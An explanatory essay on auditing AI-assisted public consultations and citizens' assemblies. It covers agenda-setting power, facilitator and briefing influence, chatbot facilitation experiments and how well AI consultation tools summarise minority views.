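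Earlier work that Ali and colleagues cite found that a chair has far less power when the group can reopen the decision indefinitely, so a chair without a deadline has a reason to invent one. If an operator merged several questions into a package, redrafted it after each round of reactions and set an arbitrary closing date, an auditor should look closely at who wrote the drafts. These results assume ideal reasoners, and real participants may be too stubborn or confused to follow the path. The result on side payments also doesn't cover groups in which any one member can block a deal, such as two companies using an AI mediator, where either can walk away.

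### Take it or leave it

A chair can gain from writing the proposal even when there is only one vote. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a single vote in which an official proposes a budget and voters can only say yes or no. If they say no, spending goes to a level the law has already fixed.

Suppose that level is 10 and the official wants 90. The median voter wants 40, with half of the other voters wanting less and half wanting more. If she dislikes overspending and underspending equally, she likes 10 and 70 equally, since each is 30 away from her ideal. She will therefore accept 69 over 10, as will everyone who wants more than she does, so the official gets 69. If anyone had been able to propose 40, it would have beaten 69.

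For a status quo *q* below the median voter's ideal *m*, the official can get almost 2*m* − *q*, up to the amount the official wants. If *m* is 40, the limit is 50 when the status quo is 30 and 80 when it is 0. The official can extract more when saying no would leave voters worse off. Romer and Rosenthal drew the odd conclusion that voters may be better off when an official can levy some tax without asking them, because this removes the threat of having no service. Their model assumes that everyone votes and that the official knows what voters want, and it covers one vote with no chance of a better offer later.

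Oregon's school budget votes offered a way to test this. Districts had to ask voters to approve budgets above a legal base, which depended on what the district had spent in 1916. In many districts the base was close to nothing, so voters who rejected a budget risked leaving their schools with hardly any money. From 1987 to 1990 the state guaranteed districts at least as many dollars as they had spent the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this guarantee sharply reduced officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative. Other things may have changed in those years, and two of the three researchers had invented the model they were testing. But the evidence comes from actual budget elections, and the effect went in the direction the model predicts.

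A public body can create the same pressure by asking residents to approve one AI-drafted recovery plan when the alternative is no plan. A 70% vote in favour would show that people prefer the plan to nothing, but not that they prefer it to other plans the same comments could have supported. The auditor should find out what happens after a no vote, who decided that, and whether anyone else may propose a plan.

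### Adding, removing and dividing

Computer scientists call many of the moves a chair can make *electoral control*, which John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick defined in 1992. A chair who knows everyone's preferences tries to change the winner by altering the structure of the election. The chair cannot change anyone's vote, but can add or remove candidates or voters, or partition either group into preliminary contests whose winners go on to a final.

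The way a consultation divides its options can change which one wins. Suppose 55 of 100 residents want a park on an empty site, 45 want housing, and each person has one vote. The park wins. But if the tool's summary lists a playground and a woodland as separate options, and the park supporters split 30 to 25, housing wins with 45, even though nobody has censored a comment or miscounted a vote. Condensing free text into a ballot, as California's wildfire engagement did, always requires deciding when two ideas are the same.

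Partition can be just as effective. In the cycle of A, B and C, the winner of a preliminary contest between A and B loses the final to C. *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* notes that dividing the voters instead is distantly related to gerrymandering. A chair can also try only to stop one option from winning, which Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, found is sometimes possible when choosing the winner is not. With approval voting, where people say yes to as many options as they like, adding options can never make the chair's favourite the sole winner if it wasn't already, but it can stop an option the chair dislikes from being the sole winner.

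Much of this research is about how hard it is for the chair to work out what to do. A voting rule is *immune* to a type of control if that type of control can never succeed. It is *vulnerable* if control can succeed and a computer can quickly determine whether it will in a given election. It is *resistant* if control can succeed but determining this is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

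Resistance offers little assurance about an ordinary consultation, though a vendor might well advertise it. A proof of resistance concerns how the work of finding a successful attack grows in the hardest cases as elections get larger. With 19 possible options there are only 524,288 sets of options to put on a ballot, and a laptop can test every one. Large cases may also be easy in practice, even if a few are extremely hard. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, call NP-hardness only a first step toward security. For several voting rules, they also built fast methods for planning combined attacks, in which a chair simultaneously adds some options, removes others and changes who votes. Proofs of resistance give no protection against a chair who finds an effective move by luck or writes a biased question.

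For a commissioner, then, immunity to a particular move is worth something, while resistance is at best a small bonus.

### If a tool can predict the votes

Almost all of these results assume that the chair knows what people want. Chairs of large groups seldom do, and their ignorance has probably protected many groups better than any rule. According to *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012), predicting the result of a controlled agenda requires specifying, among other things, the information available to each side.

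AI tools can change how much an operator knows about people's votes. The Habermas Machine already predicts how people will rank drafts they have not seen. An operator who collects votes as they arrive does not need to predict them. Faliszewski and colleagues noted years ago that an attacker might know the votes because the attacker collects them.

The following scenario is an inference from the theory, not a report of something an operator has done. An operator whose tool predicts every participant's rankings could simulate thousands of agendas before the first vote, discard those that looked strange and keep one that led to the operator's preferred result. A language model could then write a plausible reason for each question and its place in the order. If the tool also redrafted its proposals after each vote, the operator would be in nearly the same position as the chair in Ali and colleagues'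 model, though each step might look like helpful facilitation.

How well this plan would work depends on the margins. In the cycle of A, B and C, every majority is at least 65 to 35, so the plan could succeed even with poor predictions. In a meeting that splits 11 to 9, one wrong prediction could spoil it. Predictions may also fail because participants change their minds as they deliberate. A plan that relies on a long chain of close votes could therefore easily fail. An operator would do better to rely on one or two early choices that few people examine, such as which options to merge, because these can affect the result as much as many votes.

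An auditor with the recorded rankings can use the same computing power and kind of search to run a replay test on every reasonable agenda. For 19 options, a full head-to-head comparison needs only 171 pairs. If one option beats all the others, it will win any series of head-to-head votes that includes it, so long as people vote for what they prefer. If no option does because majority preferences form a cycle, whoever publishes the report should disclose this, since no order of votes would have revealed a single majority choice. Neither the replay test nor the head-to-head comparison can recover an option that never reached the ballot.

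### Checking the agenda

An audit of the agenda should therefore begin with documents from before the first vote. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly of 108 people that met over six weekends in 2020, is a good case to practise on because it is well documented. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues observed its meetings, surveyed its members and interviewed people in Parliament and government for *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (2021). The assembly didn't use an AI tool, but each of the problems they found could arise in one.

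A check should first establish who wrote the remit. Six committees of the House of Commons asked the assembly how the UK should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The target was already law, and because the question asked only how to reach it, members could not debate the target itself. The committees also gave the organisers, a charity called Involve, a list of topics, questions and priorities. This was not improper, and the record shows who did it. For an AI tool, the equivalent record should include every draft of the question, including any that a model wrote, and the names of the people who accepted or rejected each one.

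The auditor should next check which options were left out. The committees named topics to drop if time ran short, including freight transport, green investment, direct industrial emissions and the emissions from imported goods. Some members later asked why freight was missing, and facilitators often blamed a lack of time when members raised such gaps. Time was short, but the committees had already decided which topics to drop. When software turns comments into options, the auditor can draw 100 comments at random and ask two people on opposite sides of the issue to try to trace each one to the ballot. The operator should have to give a reason for every proposal that didn't get there.

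Organisers also need a reason for dividing the participants. To cover so much ground, the organisers of the assembly split its members at random into three topic groups, and members could not switch. Some recommendations were put to a vote in only one group. This was loosely a partition of voters, though a random split is a poor way to rig a result. The split weakened the results, and a civil servant described having to tell a minister that only 36 or 37 people had voted on a proposal. It also meant that members deciding how the country should travel did not know what others were deciding about what it should buy.

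Members felt the loss of control. After the first weekend, 77% said they had influenced its decisions strongly or quite a lot. After the third, when they had worked in topic groups, 29% said so. The tasks also differed between those weekends, so splitting into groups may not explain the whole drop. Yet members' agreement with the decisions barely changed, so a survey that asks only whether participants like the result can miss a problem with the agenda. In the third weekend, members voted on "future scenarios" that the assembly's expert leads had written. One member refused to take part in the first vote, saying "I didn't own them".

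Participants should also be able to add options and change the order, and the auditor should count how often they succeed. Climate Assembly UK had a board where members could post missing issues, and two topics the assembly later discussed, recovery from COVID-19 and the path to net zero, came from members' suggestions. An "add your idea" button may have no effect, so the auditor should check how many added ideas reached a vote and whether they arrived early enough for most people to see them. The order can be set by a vote of the participants or by a public random draw after the list of options closes. A random draw prevents the operator from choosing the order, but if majority preferences form a cycle, the winner will depend on chance.

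All of this takes time and money. Elstub and colleagues recommend that the commissioner set a broad topic and that members choose what to concentrate on once they have learned the basics, perhaps after the first weekend. The commissioner still gets advice on a topic it can act on, and learns what an informed public cares about. But members may spend scarce hours arguing over the agenda, fail to narrow it, or choose subjects that the commissioner will ignore. Climate Assembly UK had £560,000, and spending one weekend on the agenda would have used a sixth of its meetings. The French climate convention had €5.4 million and also split its members into groups, so more money does not remove the problem.

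Some arrangements take less time and effort. Ireland's assemblies had a small group of members comment on the timetable, the proposed speakers and the time for each topic. This is quick, but it gives some members more say than others. A commissioner can easily ask everyone through an online tool, as California did when residents rated its list of disaster issues. But residents wrote neither the list nor the final options for the vote. A commissioner who wants participants to share control of the agenda has to let them help write both, and should set aside time for this before announcing a deadline.

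## Checking the briefing, the experts and the facilitator

Even with a fair agenda, organisers choose what participants read, which experts they hear and who leads the discussion. An AI tool can write the briefing, answer questions as an expert would, and act as *facilitator*, the person or program that runs the conversation. The best evidence on how much these roles can influence a decision comes from citizens' assemblies, where researchers have watched people perform them for months.

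### The French climate convention

In 2018 the French Yellow Vests movement protested against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures they thought unfair. President Macron's response included the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what about 30 accredited researchers saw there. The citizens met for seven long weekends over nine months and produced 149 proposals. The organisers budgeted €4.5 million but spent €6.7 million, more than the €5.4 million given in an earlier count.

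A governance committee ran the convention. The prime minister picked its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, and they appointed 13 more members from think tanks, unions, business and universities. Two other seats rotated among the citizens. The committee set the procedures, invited the speakers and divided the citizens into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. These topics mostly concern how people use energy, so the convention hardly discussed how France should produce it, including the role of nuclear power.

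The committee did not always explain why it had invited an expert, and it ignored several requests from citizens for particular speakers. Experts who disagreed spoke in turn but could not challenge each other's evidence. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, adds that a speaker from the ecology ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole assembly, while one from a pro-degrowth think tank had five. The tables had no facilitators of their own, so talkative members took over some discussions while others looked at their phones.

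The line between advising and deciding was often unclear. Giraudet and colleagues saw experts push some measures and discard others. One co-chair of the committee addressed the citizens as an expert, and one of the three guarantors, whose job was to protect the convention's impartiality, gave personal opinions on some measures. The citizens were mostly grateful for the help. In a survey at the final session, 92% of the 65 respondents listed outside experts among the main sources of their opinions.

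The experts did not get their way on the carbon tax. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 respondents supported raising it to limit emissions, and the committee planned a special group on the subject. At the second session, a few citizens angrily interrupted economists who were going through the arguments for and against, saying they had not come to make up for the government's failures on the tax. One pointed to a question in the researchers' survey as proof of a hidden plan to make them endorse the tax. The researchers reread their questions, agreed that a few could look biased and rewrote them. The tax never returned to the agenda, and by the last session 57% of those voting wanted a five-year freeze before anyone discussed an increase.

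### Framing and freedom of choice

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers framed the deliberation strongly but that the citizens kept their freedom of choice. Besides the carbon tax, they cite the vote on referendums. Prominent committee members more or less openly encouraged the citizens to put their measures to a national vote, but the citizens refused for nearly all of the measures, by majorities of 60% to 80%. The citizens also adopted ideas that most experts had not suggested, such as lower speed limits on motorways.

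Some political theorists who attended the sessions argue that the citizens resisted capture by the experts. In one of their examples, experts drafted a text from the housing group's proposals, and members of the group noticed that it relied on fines and bans much more than they had intended. They complained, and the experts changed it. These theorists favour giving such assemblies more power, so they had reason to hope for this result, but the example is specific and the citizens clearly knew what they wanted.

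The citizens could be free to reject proposals and still be constrained by how the debate was framed. They could reject the carbon tax because somebody put it to them. It is much harder to reject a frame that leaves a subject out, and the citizens never forced a proper debate on nuclear power. The carbon tax episode is also weaker evidence of the group's freedom than it first appears, because a few members ended discussion of the tax even though about half of those surveyed had supported it. Those members certainly acted freely of the organisers, but it is less clear that the whole group made the decision.

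The voting procedure also makes the citizens' final approval hard to interpret. The committee explained the rules only hours before the vote and had the citizens vote on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each. All but one block passed, nearly all with at least 85% support. But each citizen had helped draft only about a fifth of the measures, and nobody could reject one measure without rejecting its whole block.

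None of this proves designer capture, which requires someone to choose or keep a frame because of its effect. The committee's meetings were closed to researchers, so the best evidence on motive is missing. At least one conflict of interest was obvious. The public council that hosted the convention held seven of the committee's fifteen permanent seats, and Macron had talked of replacing the council with a new chamber. The citizens' final report, which was supposed to be about emissions, recommended giving that council a larger role. An auditor would want to know who first suggested this recommendation and who drafted it.

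The British assembly gave its members less choice. *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations* (Demski, Cherry and colleagues, 2025) traces how Climate Assembly UK reached one of its best-known recommendations. Experts wrote three packages for the future of land travel, and members could rank the packages but not vote on their separate parts. The vote split evenly between two packages, so the final report merged them into a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and a 2% to 5% cut in car use per decade. Most of what the experts had written therefore became a recommendation, and nobody can tell which parts had attracted the votes. The members also did not back two proposals for reaching net zero before 2050, but no speaker had given them evidence for an earlier date. A vote against an option that the briefing left out reveals little about what informed people would think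 of it.

Repetition may matter as well. Demski and colleagues cite evidence from Ireland's climate assembly that how often speakers mentioned a proposal helped to explain whether members adopted it. An auditor can count the minutes, words and mentions that speakers give each option, do the same kind of count for an AI-written briefing or a chatbot's answers, and find a 50-to-5 split in an afternoon.

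Newig, in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?*, reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that experts influence what assemblies recommend. This influence was more likely to be undue when time was short, the subject was very technical, or organisers chose experts secretly or from a narrow range. In assemblies with more time, competing experts and neutral facilitators, participants were consistently able to reinterpret what experts told them and reach their own judgments. The French convention had plenty of time but little open disagreement among its experts, which may be why both sides of the argument can cite it.

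### Experiments on discussion leaders

Observers can show that an organiser had influence, but they can rarely measure how much, because assemblies differ in too many ways at once. Researchers can measure that influence by using random assignment.

Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied discussion leaders' influence at a national forum on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. The organisers picked the leaders at random from a pool of officials and civil society figures, and randomly gave some of them more than one group. The researchers could therefore test whether groups with the same leader were more alike than other groups. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, report that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in results, and that opinions moved toward the leaders'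 own. Humphreys and colleagues recorded the leaders' opinions a week after the meetings, so some leaders may have picked up their groups' views. They thought this unlikely, because leaders would have to be both very persuasive and very easily persuaded.

But leaders differ in charm, status and skill, so Spada and Vreeland isolated the effect of a leader's stated opinion by assigning it at random. In 2007 they let 107 students in a Yale politics course choose their coursework by a binding majority vote, without telling them that it was an experiment. The students met in 24 groups of about five and spent 15 minutes discussing the writing assignments and 15 discussing the exams. A moderator read a short statement at the start, middle and end of each discussion. The statements were neutral in some discussions and argued for one option in others, where the moderator also nodded or shook their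 head while students talked.

With a neutral moderator, 17% of students voted for the less popular writing assignment. When the moderator argued for it, support was about 20 percentage points higher. In the exam vote, 94% chose the popular option with a neutral moderator, and support fell by a similar amount when the moderator argued for the unpopular one. Moderators who backed the popular option had less effect, partly because most students already agreed with them. The class's final decisions did not change, because both majorities were so large and the moderators pushed in both directions. A consistent push of that size would decide a close vote.

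The moderators complained that the script paralysed them, so a moderator who spoke freely might achieve more than 20 points. But undergraduates may defer to a graduate student more than most adults would defer to a facilitator. Spada and Vreeland also treated the students as independent observations, even though members of a group influence one another, so their results are less certain than the published significance levels suggest.

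Facilitators who keep their opinions to themselves seem to matter less. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment that found no robust difference between groups with active and passive moderators when neither kind took sides. A study in Tanzania, in which a representative sample of voters deliberated about natural gas revenues, also found no evidence of facilitator effects. But procedure can still influence votes. In the Yale writing vote, giving everyone a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, though the same rule made no clear difference in the exam vote. An audit should therefore cover the facilitator's rules for taking turns as well as what the facilitator says about the options.

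### When the facilitator is a chatbot

Two experiments published in 2026, both involving Google DeepMind, used chatbots in real group deliberation. The first, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), studied 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes) or police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, ask questions and help them think through their own view and the opposing one. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

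People who used the chatbot changed their opinions after talking to it privately, before they met their group. In the other two conditions, opinions changed after the group discussion, where other people could hear the arguments and answer them. The chatbot users' group discussions also scored somewhat higher on a standard index of quality, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The same AI model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, which is awkward, although Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and a sample of human judgments.

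In the second pair of experiments, the chatbot joined the discussion. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real donations, $7,200 in all, among charities. Each group had three five-minute discussions. One experiment compared three companies' models, and the other compared two styles of AI facilitation with no facilitator. The chatbots did not help groups agree, but they shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a chatbot, and they trusted the process more in the same conditions where it shifted the result. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal in the transcripts.

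The 5.5-point figure may be too high, because Parisi and colleagues had not planned that analysis and the largest of many shifts usually looks bigger than it is. But nobody had told the chatbots to favour any charity. Neither DeepMind study tested what happens when a designer tells the chatbot to push people towards one option, and the Yale result suggests that the effect could then be much larger. A designer could do this by adding a sentence to the prompt, and participants would see the same friendly interface. Their satisfaction would not protect against this, so a commissioner should not accept a good survey score as evidence of neutrality.

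Li and colleagues cite experiments outside deliberation in which personalised one-to-one conversations with an AI durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. The AI supplied arguments and evidence, as a briefing chatbot would. The effect might be smaller in a group, where people can compare notes and hear objections, but it might be larger if the same chatbot gives everybody the same argument before they meet.

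### How many people a split-sample test needs

The direct way to check a briefing or facilitator is a split-sample test, but the test has to be large enough to notice a difference that matters. Suppose that support for a proposal would be *p*₁ with one version and *p*₂ with the other. The number of people needed for each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

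The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and the squared difference is 0.01, so *n* is about 385.

| Support with version A | Support with version B | People needed for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
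| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 72% | 74 |

Splitting an assembly of 150 leaves 75 people in each half, so comparing the halves can reliably detect only shifts of about 22 points or more. A biased briefing that moved support by 10 points could decide a close vote, and the test would probably miss it. If the test finds no shift, the commissioner should therefore not report that the briefing passed.

The 6.5-point threshold given earlier for 900 people is too low for planning a test because it doesn't account for power. If the true effect were exactly 6.5 points, the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. A test with 900 people reaches 80% power only when the true effect is about 9 points.

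All these numbers hold only if people answer separately. If they discuss the question at tables first, the commissioner should multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people at a table and *ρ* measures how much more alike answers are within a table than between tables. With tables of eight and a *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, and 385 becomes about 655. The organiser must also assign whole tables to each version.

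### Options for smaller assemblies

An assembly of 150 can test a facilitator more efficiently by giving each table both versions, one for each of two questions, in random order, so that each table serves as its own comparison. Parisi and colleagues used this approach. It needs roughly 7.85/*d*² tables, where *d* is the average difference between a table's two results divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Thirty tables of five could detect a *d* of about 0.5, a moderate effect. The first facilitator may still influence the second discussion, a problem that Spada and Vreeland noticed in their own design. The method also doesn't work for two briefings on the same question, because participants would read the second already knowing what the first said.

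The commissioner can instead test the briefing on outsiders before the assembly meets, by recruiting 770 people online, giving half of them the official briefing and half a rival version, and asking everyone the same questions. If a briefing moves readers sharply in one direction, the test will reveal this while there is still time to rewrite it. The test won't show what people would conclude after a weekend of discussion.

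If even that costs too much, the organiser can ask people on opposing sides to approve the briefing together. For a housing plan, a tenants' group and a developer could each mark what is false, missing or slanted, and the organiser could print any disagreement they fail to settle. The same people should agree on the list of experts and the time each one gets. This works only for the sides that take part. The tenants and the developer might agree to leave out a tax they both dislike, so participants need a way to ask for missing subjects and speakers, and a written reason for each refusal. The organiser should also set a deadline so that neither side can block the briefing by withholding approval.

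Publishing the AI's instructions and transcripts makes its behaviour much easier to check. In France, the organisers recorded most plenary sessions but not the small-group discussions. The researchers' own recordings were mostly unusable, so they had to rely mainly on handwritten notes, and they now recommend professional recording and transcription. A text-based AI facilitator produces a transcript automatically. An auditor can use it to count how often the facilitator mentions each option, whom it invites to speak and whose points it leaves out of its recaps. The auditor can also take the conversation up to the moment before the facilitator speaks, swap the two options throughout, and have the facilitator write its next message again. If it asks for evidence only when someone defends rent control, no matter who is speaking, the operator should explain why. The test is fair because the facilitator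 rewrites only one message, and no participant has yet responded to it.

Publishing transcripts can also expose participants. People who expect to see their words online may say less, so the organiser should ask permission, remove names and, for sensitive subjects, show the full text only to independent auditors. The chatbot's prompts contain nobody's private opinions, so the organiser can publish them online before the first session, along with the briefing and the name of the model. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about how it works and still undermine deliberation. The organiser should therefore pay at least one critic on each side, who has an interest in finding a slant, to read the material.

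## Checking the AI's summaries and the data it was trained on

Officials rarely have time to read thousands of contributions, so they read a summary, and whoever controls the summary controls most of what they learn. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, about 96% of them through campaign groups. Its staff used Consult, the British government's tool, to help find themes in the written answers. On one question, 361 people who had picked "other" explained what they wanted from the water system, and the published summary lists their top five themes. Nationalising the industry came first, at 19%, and regulation and accountability came fifth, at 9%, so a view held by 8% of them would have been left out.

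According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, experts spent 22 hours checking the results, and the tool helped ministers decide sooner to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one, which was reasonable because those submissions were technical and did not follow the questionnaire. But this meant that any mistakes by the tool would mainly affect members of the public.

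Canada's government similarly used four commercial AI models to look for common themes in 64,600 responses to 26 questions about AI policy. The title of Geist's (2026) critical article, *An Illusion of Consensus*, sums up the worry that a list of common themes makes the public look more united than it is. Few readers will check the list against the original responses.

### How well summaries cover minority views

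In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and human ratings for testing summaries. They asked 3,000 Americans for their views, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives, and five required taking a side, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance.

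Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. For each summary, six new participants wrote their own view of the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. This produced 4,500 human judgements.

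To score many more summaries, the researchers needed an automatic judge. They first tried ordinary language models, but the models' ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They then trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. On the remaining 900, its average correlation with people was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. People differ in how they rate the same summary, so no judge could reach 1. Still, a vendor's claim that another AI rated its summaries highly gives a commissioner little evidence of their quality.

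DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 models. The models' average scores fell in a narrow range, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

To test minority coverage, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries reflected the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on the question about AI. On the 1-to-5 scale people used, those gaps are about two-thirds and one-sixth of a point.

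The researchers extended the test to all ten questions, using software to pick out opinions unlike the rest. Groups of the same size picked at random had an average gap of only 0.001, compared with 0.036 for these opinions. The larger gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so switching to the model with the best overall score would not have fixed the problem.

DeliberationJudge, which measured these gaps, may be less accurate on unusual opinions because its training data contained fewer of them. Some of the opinions the software picked out may also have been off topic, and a good summary should leave those out. Newer models have since replaced all 18. But the gap appeared in every model and almost disappeared for random groups, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

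The evidence on input order is much weaker. The researchers warn in the abstract that the order in which a model reads opinions can bias its summary, but they found no such pattern in a test reported in an appendix. They gave two models up to 1,000 opinions on each of two topics and checked whether the summaries covered early or late opinions better. Coverage varied along the list without any trend. This counts against a general preference for the first or last opinions, but shuffling the same opinions could still change a particular summary, which an auditor can easily check.

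### Official evaluations of consultation tools

Consult and similar tools make a simpler kind of summary. A model draws up a list of themes, tags each response with the themes that fit, and counts the tags. Evaluators compare the tags with those that people choose, usually with an *F1 score*. This combines precision (*P*), the share of the tool's tags that people accept, with recall (*R*), the share of people's tags that the tool found:

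*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a reviewer tags a response with A and C and the tool finds only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

British officials have published several such evaluations. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) covered the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered a much larger consultation on disability benefits, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a separate tool that the department built with the Alan Turing Institute.

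| Consultation | What people did | Tool's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Consult) | Corrected the tool's tags | 0.76 |
| Disability benefits (Consult) | Corrected the tool's tags | 0.82 |
| Transport, live consultations (CAT) | Corrected the tool's tags | 0.93 |
| Transport, blind test (CAT) | Tagged responses without seeing the tool's answers | 0.75 |

The transport results suggest that people agree with the tool more when they see its answer first. A reviewer who gets a response with the boxes already ticked may accept tags they would not have chosen. The two transport tests used different questions, though, so some of the gap between 0.93 and 0.75 may come from the material. The pattern was the same for the themes themselves: CAT found about 75% of the themes that people had found on their own, but 90% of the themes on the final list when people started from its suggestions.

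Reviewers in the benefits evaluation started from Consult's tags, which weakens the claim that Consult agrees with people better than they agree with one another. A reviewer left Consult's tags unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers matched each other on 65%. If each reviewer leaves 73% of responses alone and they decide independently, both will leave the same response alone only about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Two reviewers can therefore easily match each other less often than either matches Consult, and the same would be true if a person had supplied the starting tags. The two figures also come from different rounds, and policy staff gave more feedback on the themes in between.

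The government's publicity for the water review overstated Consult's advantage in a similar comparison. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This measure favoured Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The F1 scores in the same announcement, 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between the groups, still favour Consult, but by much less.

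Consult was weakest at detecting responses that its list of themes didn't cover. In the Scottish evaluation, it used the tag "Other" 47 times for responses that fitted no theme, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed a tag marking the person as having given no reason, so Consult had wrongly recorded some people as giving none. Some of the reviewers' "Other" tags were mistakes or just marked a negative tone. But when the reviewers looked back, they found most of the missing themes in Consult's first, longer list. Those themes were lost when the list was shortened, so an auditor should always ask for the long list.

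Errors in individual tags can also change which theme ranks first. Makinson and colleagues conclude that corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, and themes did move by about one place or less on average. But in the question they use as an example, Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 responses to B's 277. After the reviewers' corrections, B led by 329 to 250. If A were "ban the procedure" and B were "license it", a minister would have been wrongly told that more responses supported a ban.

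The benefits evaluation's ranking test excluded themes with less than 5% of responses, because small changes in their counts can move them many places. That is good statistical practice, but it means the test cannot show whether the tool treats small themes fairly. The Incubator for AI did check whether Consult worked worse for disabled people, the most obvious risk in that consultation, and found practically no difference. Reviewers judged that 4.41% of responses from disabled people fitted none of the listed themes, compared with 4.39% of responses from others.

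All of these bodies evaluated tools they had built themselves, though Consult's code is open and outsiders can run it. In May 2025 the UK government announced that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. Some other bodies are more cautious. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a consultation on high-risk uses of AI in which software helped with the summary but staff read every response.

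Reading every response gives up much of the saving. The Department for Transport has a cheaper compromise, in which people read a random sample of responses and use it to correct CAT's list of themes before CAT tags anything. The department estimates that CAT still saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a medium-sized consultation. CAT also looks separately for rare themes, which should help small groups. The people reading the sample should list its themes before they see CAT's list, so that the list does not influence them.

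### Training the Habermas Machine

A model's training shapes its summaries, as does the wording of the prompt. Developers train the model on examples of what they consider good writing, which participants seldom see. The Habermas Machine is a useful case because DeepMind described its training in detail and published the data.

To train the model that drafts statements, Tessler and colleagues asked groups of participants for their opinions, had the model draft statements based on those opinions, and asked the participants to rate the drafts. They kept drafts with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7 and trained the model to write more like them. They did this three times, with new participants and roughly 5,000 examples each time.

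The filter uses the average rating, which hides who was unhappy. Suppose four people give a draft 7 and the fifth gives it 1. The average is 5.8, so the researchers keep the draft as a model for future statements. If all five give another draft a 5, the average is exactly 5 and the researchers discard it. A designer who most wanted to leave nobody out could have set a minimum for the lowest rating instead.

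The model that predicts members' preferences learned from rankings. Participants ranked four drafts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, such as "this person preferred draft *a* to draft *b*". Given the question, one person's written opinion and one draft, the model produces a score, *s*. The predicted chance that the person prefers *a* to *b* is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*ₐ − *s*_b))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the real rankings as closely as possible. The model's only information about a person is one paragraph they wrote, averaging 65 words, so it may work better for people who write clearly.

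Everyone whose ratings shaped these models lived in the United Kingdom, and the researchers recruited most of them through an online platform for paid tasks. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think the results depend on anything specific to Britain. They got similar results with a representative sample of 200 people, but those people were British too. A city in another country would be using British raters' idea of a good compromise, so it should have local people rate some statements before relying on the system.

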